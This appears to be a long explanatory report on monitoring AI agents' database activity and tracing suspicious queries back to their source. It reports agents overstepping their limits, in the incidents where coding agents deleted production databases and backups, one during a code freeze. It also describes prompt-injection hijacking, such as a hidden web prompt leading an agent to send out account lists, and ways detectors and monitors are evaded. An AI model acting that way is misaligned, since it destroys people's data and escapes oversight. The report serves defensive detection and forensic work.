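Language models can use the full wording of a query instead of a list of its tables and columns. Shlezinger, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for SQL Behavior-Based Database Intrusion Detection*, tested this on two datasets. For the first, they simulated a database with nine tables and three groups of users (human resources, finance and database administrators), each with about 100 distinct queries. For the second, they installed open-source customer management software on their own machines and collected about 500 distinct queries per user. These queries averaged 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 12 in the simulated database.

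Their system has two parts. The part aimed at outsiders uses DistilBERT, a lighter version of the language model BERT, to turn each statement into 768 numbers. Three standard outlier detectors then measure how far the statement is from those in a learning period, and the system averages their scores. The researchers' examples of anomalies are data leaks (selecting sensitive columns), sabotage (such as `DROP TABLE`) and SQL injection. They show in graphs that abnormal statements tended to score higher, but they don't give a detection or false-alarm rate for this part.

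The part for insiders resembles the older role classifier. A model estimates the probability that each user sent a statement, and the system raises an alarm if the most likely user is not the right one, or is the right one but with an unusually low probability. Each user has a separate threshold, set at the lowest winning probability in a validation set. One user's threshold was 0.868, so a later statement that the model attributed to that user with a probability of 0.80 would raise an alarm.

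The researchers compared six models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies detected). SetFit trains a text classifier from few examples, and the two LSTMs are an older kind of neural network.

| Model | Simulated data, least training | Simulated data, most training | Customer software, least training | Customer software, most training |
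|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetFit | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| DistilBERT | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| BERT | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| LLaMA | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| LSTM | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The best results are impressive but need a lot of training data. The study lists training sizes of up to 660,000 but had only about 500 distinct queries per user after removing duplicates, and it doesn't explain the difference. If the test statements were close variants of those in training, the scores would overstate how well the method works on an agent that keeps writing new SQL.

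The data preparation also discards evidence. Shlezinger and colleagues replace literal values with question marks and remove repeated queries so that frequent ones don't dominate training. A program that runs the same lookup for 50,000 customers would leave a single training example.

None of the study's data came from agents. Shlezinger and colleagues expect outsiders to reveal themselves because imitating normal SQL takes either access to the application's code or risky trial and error. This assumption doesn't suit agents, which use trial and error in their ordinary work.

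### Why most alarms are false

When bad statements are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. A detector's precision *P* depends on the share of statements that are bad (π), the share of bad statements it flags (*t*), and the share of harmless statements it flags (*f*).

*P* = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents send a million statements in a month and ten of those statements are bad. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags, on average, 9.5 of the bad statements and about 1,000 of the other 999,990. Its precision is 9.5/1,009.5, or about 0.9%, so an analyst would read over 100 alarms for each real one.

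Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. Even if the detector caught all ten bad statements, precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise precision to nearly 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag at most about one harmless statement in 100,000.

Published detectors are far from this. At the 17.1% false-alarm rate Kamra and colleagues measured, the same month of a million statements would bring 171,000 false alarms. Shlezinger and colleagues report a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.98 for SetFit on the customer software. They trained on equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions. If the test data had the same mix, those figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms that month.

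An analyst would need 167 hours, roughly a month's work, to review 1,000 false alarms at ten minutes each. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the resulting "alert fatigue", in which analysts who receive too many alarms struggle to tell real threats from false ones. Analysts can sometimes dismiss hundreds of alarms at once because the alarms share a fingerprint, but this is harder when an agent words each query differently.

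### Scoring whole tasks

Scoring whole tasks instead of single statements reduces the number of items to judge. At 13 statements per task, a million statements make up about 77,000 tasks. The table below assumes that the ten bad statements belong to ten different tasks and that the detection rate stays at 95%.

| What the detector scores | Items | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
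| Each statement | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Each task, flagged if any of its statements is | 76,923 | 1.3% | 994 | 0.9% |
| Each task, from all its statements together | 76,923 | 0.1% | 77 | 11% |

The middle row shows that grouping the alarms isn't enough. A harmless task has 13 chances to set off a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.999^13, or 1.3%, if the errors are independent. If the errors cluster in a few odd tasks, somewhat fewer harmless tasks are flagged. The improvement in the last row requires a detector that uses information from the whole task, such as the total number of rows returned or all the tables read. If all ten bad statements came from a single task, precision would be about 1% again because there would be only one bad task to find, but catching it would expose all ten statements.

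The detector also needs a task or trace identifier to group statements by task, because a pooled session can mix several tasks. It can score a whole task only after the task ends, which is too late to block any of the task's queries.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied the precision formula to whole agent sessions. A hijacked agent follows instructions an attacker has planted in the data it reads. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each detector ranks sessions. AUROC is the probability that a random attacked session scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One detector based on tool use and general behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. When 0.1% of sessions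 were attacks, its precision was 0.4%.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. The same detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. When 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the mix of harmless sessions. Requests like the finance director's ten-year comparison belong in such a test because they are unusual but legitimate.

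### When the agent changes

Baselines and learned profiles rely on an account behaving much as it did before. They therefore suit conventional software better than agents, whose queries can change with their tasks, their model or, as in the Berkeley experiment, a few hints added to the prompt.

If developers change an agent's prompt every week, a 14-day baseline always includes activity from an earlier version. A better prompt could then trigger a false alert by causing a sudden drop in schema queries. Mixing versions also widens the baseline's usual range, which can hide a real change.

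Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on sessions with 103 tools, then hid more and more of the tool names during testing. A neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls falsely flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the names were visible and 73.7% when none were. Most of this increase occurred because the network had never encountered an unknown tool during training. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7%, although the detector still ranked sessions less well without the names.

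The evidence on new tasks is mixed. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested detectors trained on tool names, response lengths and a code derived from the arguments. AUROC was 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but only 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise tasks rather than attacks. Abbasi and colleagues found little loss on new tasks, probably because their new tasks used the same tools as the old ones. Tables may matter in a similar way for a database agent. A new question about familiar tables should depart less from the agent's profile than a new project with tables the agent has never read.

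The obvious remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each version of the agent, starting a new one whenever the prompt or model changes. But each new baseline begins with little history, and anything the agent does during that early period is treated as normal, including misuse. Adjusting only the alert threshold is quicker but unreliable. When Abbasi and colleagues moved detectors to a new subject area, they reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled sessions. One detector's false-alarm rate fell from 50–72% to 22–31%, which is still far too high. In a separate check at a 2% attack rate, the neural network then caught only 12–27% of attacks.

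Some features of an agent's queries should change less than others. A new prompt may change how many times an agent samples a table, but it shouldn't make an agent that only reads data start writing it or access a forbidden table. Baselines also suit servers that compose the SQL in their own code, because the statements should keep much the same form when the model changes.

### Comparing a query with its task

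Another approach compares each query with the user's request instead of the agent's past behavior. The detector takes the request and the agent's actions so far and scores whether the latest action serves the request, usually with a language model. It raises an alert if the action seems to serve some other goal. For example, if the manager asks about late orders and the agent looks up a driver's phone number, the lookup plainly doesn't match the request, even if such lookups are common.

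Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The model's prompt includes the names and arguments of the tool calls but not their results, so instructions planted in the results don't reach the model directly. The monitor needs no baseline, and it doesn't go out of date when the agent is replaced by a new version.

Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a set of recorded agent sessions involving office work, travel, banking and Slack. It had an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the monitoring model and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Detectors they had trained on a different benchmark, AgentDrift, scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on the same sessions, no better than chance. Meta had already evaluated the AlignmentCheck prompt on AgentDojo, so AlignmentCheck's scores may be somewhat inflated.

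The monitor still raises too many false alarms to be used alone. With the Llama model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% when 2% of sessions are attacks. If those rates held for the 77,000 database tasks above, it would raise nine real alarms and about 13,300 false ones. It could instead check only the tasks already flagged by a method that takes less compute. If that first method flagged 95% of bad tasks and 1% of harmless ones, the monitor would check fewer than 800 tasks and raise eight or nine real alarms and about 133 false ones. This assumes that the two methods' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful because both may flag the same unusual request.

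Exploration, such as sampling a table on a guess, probably causes some of the false alarms. The monitor also depends on informative names. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool name in AgentDrift, the monitor's AUROC there fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A database agent may send everything through one tool named `execute_sql`, so the monitor would have to rely on the SQL, where a table name like `T3` would provide little information.

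The simpler check described earlier compares the tables an agent reads with those its task needs, without using a language model. It works only if the agent's tasks fall into a few clear types. A request such as "find out why we are losing customers" could justify reading almost any table.

Both versions need information about the task from the host. Neither flags a query that breaks company policy if the user asked for it, as the clerk did. The methods therefore catch different things, as the invented examples show:

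| Activity | Fixed rules | Rows per statement | Learned role profile | Comparison with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's email lookup in a forbidden table | Caught | Missed | Missed if common in training | Missed, because the task requires it |
| Director's ten-year comparison | No alarm | No alarm, because it returns few rows | False alarm possible | No alarm |
| Unneeded lookup of a driver's phone number | Missed | Missed | Missed if dispatchers use the same role | Probably caught |
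| 50,000 single customer lookups | Caught, if direct reads are forbidden | Missed without a running total | Missed if single lookups are normal | Caught, unless the task involves every customer |

### Tests on recorded agent activity

Several recent studies test detectors on agent traces, records of an agent's steps and tool calls. In most, the share of anomalous traces is far higher than a company would expect. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. None varied that share, so their published precision figures are a poor guide to performance when attacks are rare.

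Zavrak's study is the closest to database work. It uses RAS-Eval, a benchmark of MCP tool calls with 80 tasks in five areas, including databases. Adding the content of arguments and responses raised AUROC on new tasks from 0.640 to 0.917, and a simpler classifier on the same content reached 0.975. This suggests that a log of tool names and times is much less useful than one with the SQL and results, although the fuller log creates a greater privacy risk. Small changes were still hard to detect. In one test, the detector caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses but only 36.8% of those that altered arguments alone, as changing one customer number in a query would. Zavrak gives no separate result for the database tasks.

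Other studies look for poor work as well as attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) alters successful runs to create anomalies, including invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant actions. *OpenClawBench* (2026) found that, among runs in one benchmark that had passed an outcome check, 9.33% still contained anomalies in their steps. The best detector in *OpenClawBench*, a language model trained to detect such anomalies, had an F1 of 0.729, compared with about 0.43 for GPT-5.4.

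Speed matters if a detector has to approve each query before it runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88–0.94 on synthetic data with a delay of 32 milliseconds, compared with 556–734 milliseconds for language models acting as judges. A half-second delay is trivial for a long-running report but would make a 0.04-second lookup more than ten times slower. Such judges are easier to use after the task has finished.

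High scores in these tests may also reflect how researchers built the data. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones, so Abbasi and colleagues could get an AUROC of 0.998 just by searching for them. A real attacker doesn't have to use those phrases. On AgentDrift, some detectors relied heavily on the length of tool results, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut one detector's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent.

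None of these studies reports results on SQL that agents sent to a production database. Kamra and colleagues used real SQL from conventional applications, and Shlezinger and colleagues generated theirs. To know how a detector would perform, a company has to test it on its own agents, by planting statements such as the driver lookup to measure detection and running ordinary work to measure false alarms. Measuring false alarms takes a lot of data. If 300,000 independent, harmless statements produced no false alarms, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about one in 100,000.

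## How investigators trace a suspicious query to its source

When a detector flags a query, an investigator has to trace it back to its cause. This example is invented, but its database fields are real. On Tuesday 6 October 2026, a check on row counts raises an alarm at a British company that uses Azure SQL. At 14:03:12, the service account `assistant-svc` read 48,000 rows from `payslips`, a table with a year of monthly payslips for 4,000 employees. Three agents and a reporting program share the account.

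### From the audit record to the MCP server

The investigator starts with the audit record. Microsoft documents all the fields below, but on an ordinary SQL Server the record would lack the connection ID, duration and row count.

| Field | Value | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `event_time` | 2026-10-06 14:03:12.3 | Events at the same moment in other logs |
| `duration_milliseconds` | 2,100 | The time the query started |
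| `server_principal_name` | `assistant-svc` | The four programs that share the account |
| `session_id` | 87 | The session in live views and event traces |
| `connection_id` | `6f1c0a52-...` | Other statements on the same connection |
| `client_ip` | 10.0.4.12 | The machine that sent the query |
| `application_name` | `mcp-server` | The program, if it gave its real name |
| `obo_middle_tier_app_id` | NULL | Nothing, because the server logged in with a password |
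| `session_context` | Empty | Nothing |
| `response_rows` | 48,000 | A result of the same size in other logs |
| `statement` | `SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE pay_date >= '2025-10-01'` | The same text in other logs |

Azure SQL's default policy records a batch when it completes, so the query probably started at 14:03:10.2, which is 2.1 seconds before the recorded time. If a long statement had filled several records, as can happen on SQL Server, the investigator would have rejoined them by matching the session, time and action code, as Microsoft explains.

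SQL Server can reuse a session number after the session closes, so the investigator uses the unique connection ID to list everything the connection carried between 14:00 and 14:06. The 31 statements include counts of late orders and a lookup of a driver's phone number. Most come from other people's tasks because the connection belongs to a pool. A query that read the column names of `payslips` at 14:03:05 looks related, but it ran on a different connection. When connections are pooled, the investigator therefore has to search by login and table as well as by connection, and can't assume that neighbouring statements belong together.

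The company's network inventory lists 10.0.4.12 as the machine that runs its MCP server. This lookup can fail if the server runs in containers, which are copies of a program that a cloud platform starts and stops as needed. The platform may give the same address to another container minutes later, so the investigator needs a record of which container had it at 14:03. If several containers share one outgoing address, the investigator has to search all their logs.

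If the audit record contained an agent label or trace identifier, the investigator could simply look up the query in the MCP server's log. The server can store an identifier with the procedure `sp_set_session_context`, and it then appears in the record's `session_context` field, whereas an identifier stored in `context_info` does not. Nobody at this company had set up such an identifier, so the investigator has to match the audit record to the log by time and query text.

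### Matching by time and text

The MCP server's log contains one call with the same SQL, but the server received it at 14:03:07.0, 3.2 seconds before the query seems to have started. To find out whether this gap matters, the investigator picks five statements that appear exactly once in each log that day. For all five, the gap is between 3.1 and 3.3 seconds. Either the server's clock is slow or there is a steady delay, and either way, adding 3.2 seconds to the server's times lines up the two logs.

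Time zones cause larger errors. The host application's log uses British time, which is an hour ahead of UTC until 25 October. An investigator who forgot this and searched the log for 14:03 would find what the assistant was doing an hour before the payroll query.

With both logs loaded into tables, this query finds calls with identical text that arrived within two seconds of the expected time:

```sql
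SELECT m.request_id, m.client_name, m.received_at, m.result_rows
FROM audit_rows AS a
JOIN mcp_log AS m
  ON m.sql_text = a.statement
 AND ABS(DATEDIFF(millisecond,
       DATEADD(millisecond, 3200, m.received_at),
       DATEADD(millisecond, -a.duration_milliseconds, a.event_time))) <= 2000
WHERE a.connection_id = '6f1c0a52-...' AND a.response_rows = 48000;
```

How far to trust a match depends on how easily an unrelated call could fit by chance. If calls arrive at a rate of λ per second, the window is *w* seconds wide, and a share *p* of calls have the same text, the expected number of coincidental matches is λ*wp*. If calls arrive independently, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ*wp*). Suppose the agents send 13,000 statements in an eight-hour day, or about 0.45 a second:

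| What must match | Share of calls | Chance of a coincidence, 4-second window | Chance of a coincidence, 60-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 100% | 84% | Over 99.9% |
| Time and the text of a common lookup | 5% | 9% | 74% |
| Time and the text of the payroll query | 1 in 13,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Timestamps alone are almost useless for tracing a query on a busy server. For a common lookup, the reliability of a match depends on how well the investigator has corrected for clock differences, but the payroll query is rare enough that a rough correction would do. Literal values make a query's text rarer, so an investigator should compare full statements where possible and use fingerprints only when the full text doesn't match. Agents send queries in bursts and retry them, so coincidental matches are more likely than the formula's estimate.

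A false match can arise by coincidence, but it might also arise because a developer saw the agent's SQL and ran it again by hand a moment later. In that case, the database would have two records and the MCP server only one call. Here there is one of each, and the server's log also gives the result as 48,000 rows. The match is therefore very likely correct, although an identifier from the server would have been better evidence.

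An exact comparison of the recorded statement with the tool call fails if the database cut off the statement or the server added a comment to it. It also fails if the server writes the SQL itself, because the tool call then contains only a table name and some filters. The investigator can compare those with the statement, but many more calls will match.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, automate a similar kind of matching on the machine where an agent runs. They use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. Their tool captures the agent's exchanges with its model and records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or make network connections. It links an action to a model's response using three signals:

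- The agent's own process, or one that it started, carried out the action.
- The action came within a short window after the response (100–500 milliseconds).
- A filename, address or command from the response appears in the action.

In one test, a project's README file sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second language model identified the attack. Zheng and colleagues say that these signals can "definitively establish" causal links, but they report only three case studies and no error rate for the links. In the payroll case, the method would also trace only part of the query's path. It could connect a model's response to a call to the MCP server, but not to the database query, because the server is on another machine and its pooled database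 connections were already open.

### From the tool call to the person

The matching entry in the MCP server's log has the client application's name, the tool, the SQL and a request ID, but not the conversation. Some servers also log the user's credential, which would identify the user. This one doesn't, so the investigator looks up the request ID in the host's agent log. Clients number their own requests, so two clients can use the same ID, and the investigator also has to match the client name and time.

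The host's log shows that the call came from a sub-agent, which is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. The sub-agent's entire instruction was "Retrieve all payslips for the past 12 months." Its log entry also includes the ID of the conversation that started it. In that conversation, a finance analyst named Priya Patel had asked, "How much did each department spend on overtime in the past year?" The main agent shortened her question when it passed on the work, leaving out the words "department" and "overtime". Without the conversation ID, the investigator might have concluded that somebody had asked for everyone's payslips.

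| Time (UTC, corrected) | Record | Event | Key to the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31 | Host's log | Patel asks about overtime | Conversation ID |
| 14:02:40 | Host's log | Main agent reads a page of payroll definitions | Conversation ID |
| 14:02:58 | Host's log | Main agent starts the sub-agent | Sub-agent ID |
| 14:03:05 | All three logs | Sub-agent reads the columns of `payslips` | Sub-agent ID |
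| 14:03:10 | Host's and MCP server's logs | Sub-agent calls `execute_sql` | SQL text and time |
| 14:03:12 | Audit log | Query finishes and returns 48,000 rows | Request ID of the matched call |
| 14:03:40 | Host's log | Patel receives 11 department totals | None |

The host's log also shows no email, upload or saved file after the query, which matters to the employees whose payslips the agent read.

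Investigators often can't trace a query to its source when one agent has delegated work to another. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Agent A gives a task to Agent B, and B's tool calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that A started the task. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for governing agents, calls this kind of lost link "attribution dilution" and suggests keeping records as a tree in which actions remain linked to the agents that delegated them. Besanson tested the design on a simulated purchasing task, but the main results concern rule violations and provide little evidence of how well the tree would work in an investigation.

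Even a complete tree wouldn't be enough if the host stored only the sub-agent's summary. An investigator can compare the original request with each delegated instruction if the host keeps them together.

Expired logs also break the chain. Suppose the company keeps audit records for a year, MCP server logs for 90 days and the host's log for 30 days. If nobody reviews the alarm for six weeks, the host's record of the query will have expired. The investigator can trace the query back to the MCP server and see the SQL and the client application, but can't find Patel. It is therefore best to copy the host's log first, even though the investigator will read it last.

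Attempts to contain an incident can also destroy evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions* reports that 42% of organisations contain agents by shutting down the computing environment where they run. Any log stored only in that environment may be lost.

Nian and colleagues point out that investigators cannot later recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. They test a partial substitute for missing logs that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. After they removed all agent names from the text, the method still attributed 21–24% of it correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. A company would have to install the method in advance, and a one-line SQL statement probably has too few words to carry the pattern.

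### What agent logs record

If 10.0.4.12 had been a developer's laptop, investigators might have had no central host log to search. Some organisations fill this gap with hooks, which are points where an agent's host application runs an outside program. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company used hooks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A script of about 280 lines runs when a session starts, when the agent calls a tool, reads a file or runs a command, and when a sub-agent starts or stops. In two months it recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines.

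Each of Elastic's records has the time, user, machine, session ID, tool, MCP server and model. For a payroll query from a laptop, the record should also include the SQL, in a stored copy of the data that Cursor passed to the script. Only commands that the agent runs trigger a hook, so the record would also show that the agent, rather than the developer, ran the query. The laptop's ordinary security software can't show this because commands from both appear under the developer's account.

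Elastic chose not to record prompts, model responses or file contents, so that employees would accept the monitoring. An investigator could therefore learn whose agent sent the query and which files it had opened beforehand, but not what the person had asked for. An MCP server's log also omits the person's request, but if the server runs on a central machine, a developer can't easily alter the log.

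A missing hook record is weak evidence that no agent was involved. Elastic lists several innocent and less innocent causes:

- The script approves each action before writing anything, so an error leaves a gap in the log while the agent carries on.
- Cursor loads hooks only when it starts, so a machine can have them installed for days without recording anything.
- A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and on a Mac the user can edit the local log before it reaches the central store.
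- Local copies disappear after 30 days.
- Elastic's search language returns at most 1,000 rows by default, so the relevant event may have been cut from the results.

Elastic suggests looking for machines that remain active after their hook events stop. It also found more than 300 MCP servers in its records, 86% of which had only one or two users. An investigator may therefore trace a query to a server that the security team has never heard of.

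Investigators can't rely on the assistant's own account of why it read the payslips, because a language model keeps no separate record of how it produced an earlier response. It writes an explanation from the text available to it now, which may no longer include the original instruction or the page it read. The main agent may never have received the sub-agent's SQL at all. A leading question such as "Why did you export everyone's salary?" may also produce an apology and a plausible motive for something that didn't happen. If someone planted instructions in the page, those instructions may still be in the conversation and affect the model's answer.

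The explanation can still provide leads. If the assistant says it relied on a document, the investigator can check whether the log shows it reading that document before 14:03:10. The investigator should save the logs before asking anything, because the new exchange becomes part of the conversation. Any reasoning the model wrote before the call is better evidence than a later account, since the investigator's questions can't have influenced it. That reasoning may still leave out what led to the query.

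### Testing rival explanations

Tracing the query to Patel's conversation doesn't prove that she asked for the payslips. Five explanations would fit the original alarm: a person using the shared login, a scheduled job, a legitimate request, instructions planted in data the agent had read, or an agent error. The table lists the record that best distinguishes each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Record that separates them | What it shows here |
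|---|---|---|
| Person or scheduled job | Job scheduler's history | No job ran between 14:00 and 14:05 |
| Person or any of the three agent explanations | MCP server's log, then the host's log | A model produced a tool call with the same SQL |
| Scheduled job or any of the three agent explanations | Scheduler's history and the start of the conversation | Patel typed the question |
| Legitimate request or planted instructions | Text of everything the agents read before the call | Definitions of pay terms only |
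| Legitimate request or agent error | Patel's question and the sub-agent's instruction | She asked for totals by department |
| Planted instructions or agent error | The same text, compared with the sub-agent's instruction | Nothing in it asks for payslips |

If a person uses the agent's database login, their query can look like the agent's. Someone who had copied the password would usually connect from a different address, but an engineer working on the MCP server's machine would connect from the same one. That engineer could also call the server's SQL tool by hand with a test program, which would leave a normal entry in the MCP log. The host's log rules out a manual call because it contains the model response that requested the call.

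An agent can also run as a scheduled job. If the company had set an agent to run a saved prompt every Tuesday at 14:00, the host's log would show a conversation that no person had started, and the investigator would look for whoever created the schedule.

To decide whether a request was legitimate, the investigator needs to know what Patel asked for and what she was allowed to have. Approval records can help. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by the login software company Auth0, describes a system in which an agent requests permission for a sensitive action and the user approves or refuses it on a phone. The system logs the request and whether the user approved it, refused it or let it expire. An approved request to export payslips, with the same task ID as the query, would be strong evidence that Patel wanted them. The lack of one means little unless the company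 requires approval for such exports. If it does, but its logs have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from them whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a policy "undecidable" from the record.

Planted instructions are harder to test for, because the chain from Patel to the query would look the same with or without them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the path of authority, which shows who delegated what to whom, from the path of information, which shows where each piece of text came from. If the definitions page had contained "always retrieve full payslips", the agent would have got the idea for the query from the page while still acting on Patel's authority.

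The investigator should therefore read the page as it was when the agent read it. The best copy is the tool result in the host's log, because somebody may have edited the page since. The investigator should read the raw text, because a web page can contain instructions that don't appear on screen, as in Zheng and colleagues' test. If the log shows only that the agent opened the page, and not the text it received, planted instructions remain possible.

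In this case, the full text contains nothing about retrieving payslips, so the remaining explanation is an agent error. The log gives fairly direct evidence of one, because it shows the main agent turning a question about department totals into a request for every payslip. The investigator could also repeat Patel's question 20 times on a test copy of the system. Getting the same overly broad instruction in several runs would support the finding, but if it never appeared, the error might just be rare.

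### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a set of records supports attribution. Both use a responsibility chain, which runs from whatever carried out an action back to whoever originally requested it. The recovered part of a chain starts at the action and stops at the first missing link.

- Attribution Completeness (AC) = relevant actions with a fully recovered chain / all relevant actions
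- Attribution Chain Depth (ACD) = total length of the recovered parts / all relevant actions

For the payroll query, the chain is MCP server, sub-agent, main agent, Patel, so its length is 4. The earlier query for column names has the same chain. Reading the definitions page has a chain of 3 (document tool, main agent, Patel), and starting the sub-agent has a chain of 2 (main agent, Patel). Counting these four actions as the relevant ones gives the following results:

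| Surviving records | Recovered length: page, delegation, column query, payroll query | AC | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Audit and MCP server logs | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0/4 = 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| All logs, but no link from the sub-agent to its parent | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 9/4 = 2.25 |
| All logs | 3, 2, 4, 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 13/4 = 3.25 |

The MCP server's log adds nothing to either score because it identifies the host application but not the sub-agent. The scores would stay the same even if the log recorded Patel's name, since the two agents between her and the server would still be missing. But her name would help an investigator greatly, because Patel could say what she had asked for. On-behalf-of access has the same problem under these measures.

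ACD is also hard to compare between systems, because its maximum depends on how many agents are in the chain. A score of 2.25 is below the maximum here but would be impossible in a system where every chain had two links. Nian and colleagues treat ACD as a diagnostic figure and use only AC to define an auditable system. They leave each organisation to set its own AC threshold and give no advice on what it should be.

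Both measures require the true chain, which an investigator doesn't know at the start, so they are more useful for testing a logging system before an incident. Neither includes a rule for counting a link that someone inferred from matching times and text. The chain also doesn't include the administrator who gave a shared account access to payslips, although that decision made the agent's mistake possible.

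*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 28% of survey respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all environments. Another 46% said they could do so only in some environments, 9% said they couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure. The report discloses that Strata Identity, which sells identity management software, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The alliance, an industry non-profit, collected 285 responses online from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 and analysed them itself.

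Strata describes the same 28% as able to trace actions to "a human sponsor", which is a stricter test. A company that can trace the payroll query only as far as its MCP server wouldn't meet it, because it hasn't identified Patel. If some respondents counted tracing an action to a system, the share that could name a person would be below 28%. The figure is also a year old and self-reported, and the survey didn't test whether respondents could trace a real query. Many may have had little experience to judge from, since only 40% of organisations in the survey had agents in production, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

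## What published incidents show about database records

The investigator in the payroll example could start from an audit record because the agent had sent SQL to the database, but real incidents don't always leave an audit record. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS with one request to the company's hosting provider. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

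### PocketOS: deletion without SQL

PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway, which stores a database's files on a volume, a disk in the cloud. Customers' software can delete volumes through Railway's API. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) reports that, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, an AI agent found an access token in an unrelated file, then deleted the volume and its backups.

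For a database engine, losing its volume is much like a disk failure. The engine may log that it can't read its files, but it receives no `DROP` or `DELETE` to record. The agent didn't need a database login either, so no live view would have shown a session for the deletion. Statement records couldn't have given a warning, however they were configured.

The relevant record here is the provider's API log, which should contain the time, the token, the operation and the volume's ID. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms that its API received and carried out an authenticated request. But the post cites no API log, and the command it prints comes from the founder's public post. Even a complete log might not identify the agent, because a deployment script using the same token would have left much the same entry. Evidence that an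 agent sent the request has to come from Cursor's records or from Crane.

The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but Abdelwahab admits the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Giving each program its own narrow token would limit the damage and, like a separate database login, make the log easier to interpret.

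Railway initially indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups, but it later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, although Railway still had copies at another site. Deletions through the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, and Railway has since added the same delay to deletions through its API.

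The agent's reason for the deletion is less certain. Abdelwahab writes that the agent considered the deletion a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. Railway couldn't have learned this from an API request, so this account presumably comes from Crane or from the agent's explanation.

Alexey Grigorev described a similar loss. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped 2.5 years of records and the recovery snapshots while he was using it to move a website to Amazon's cloud. If an agent deletes a whole database server along with its logs, investigators can check Amazon's own record of administrative requests.

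### Agents that used database commands

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) also reports that the agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Like any explanation a model gives afterwards, the apology is weak evidence of what happened.

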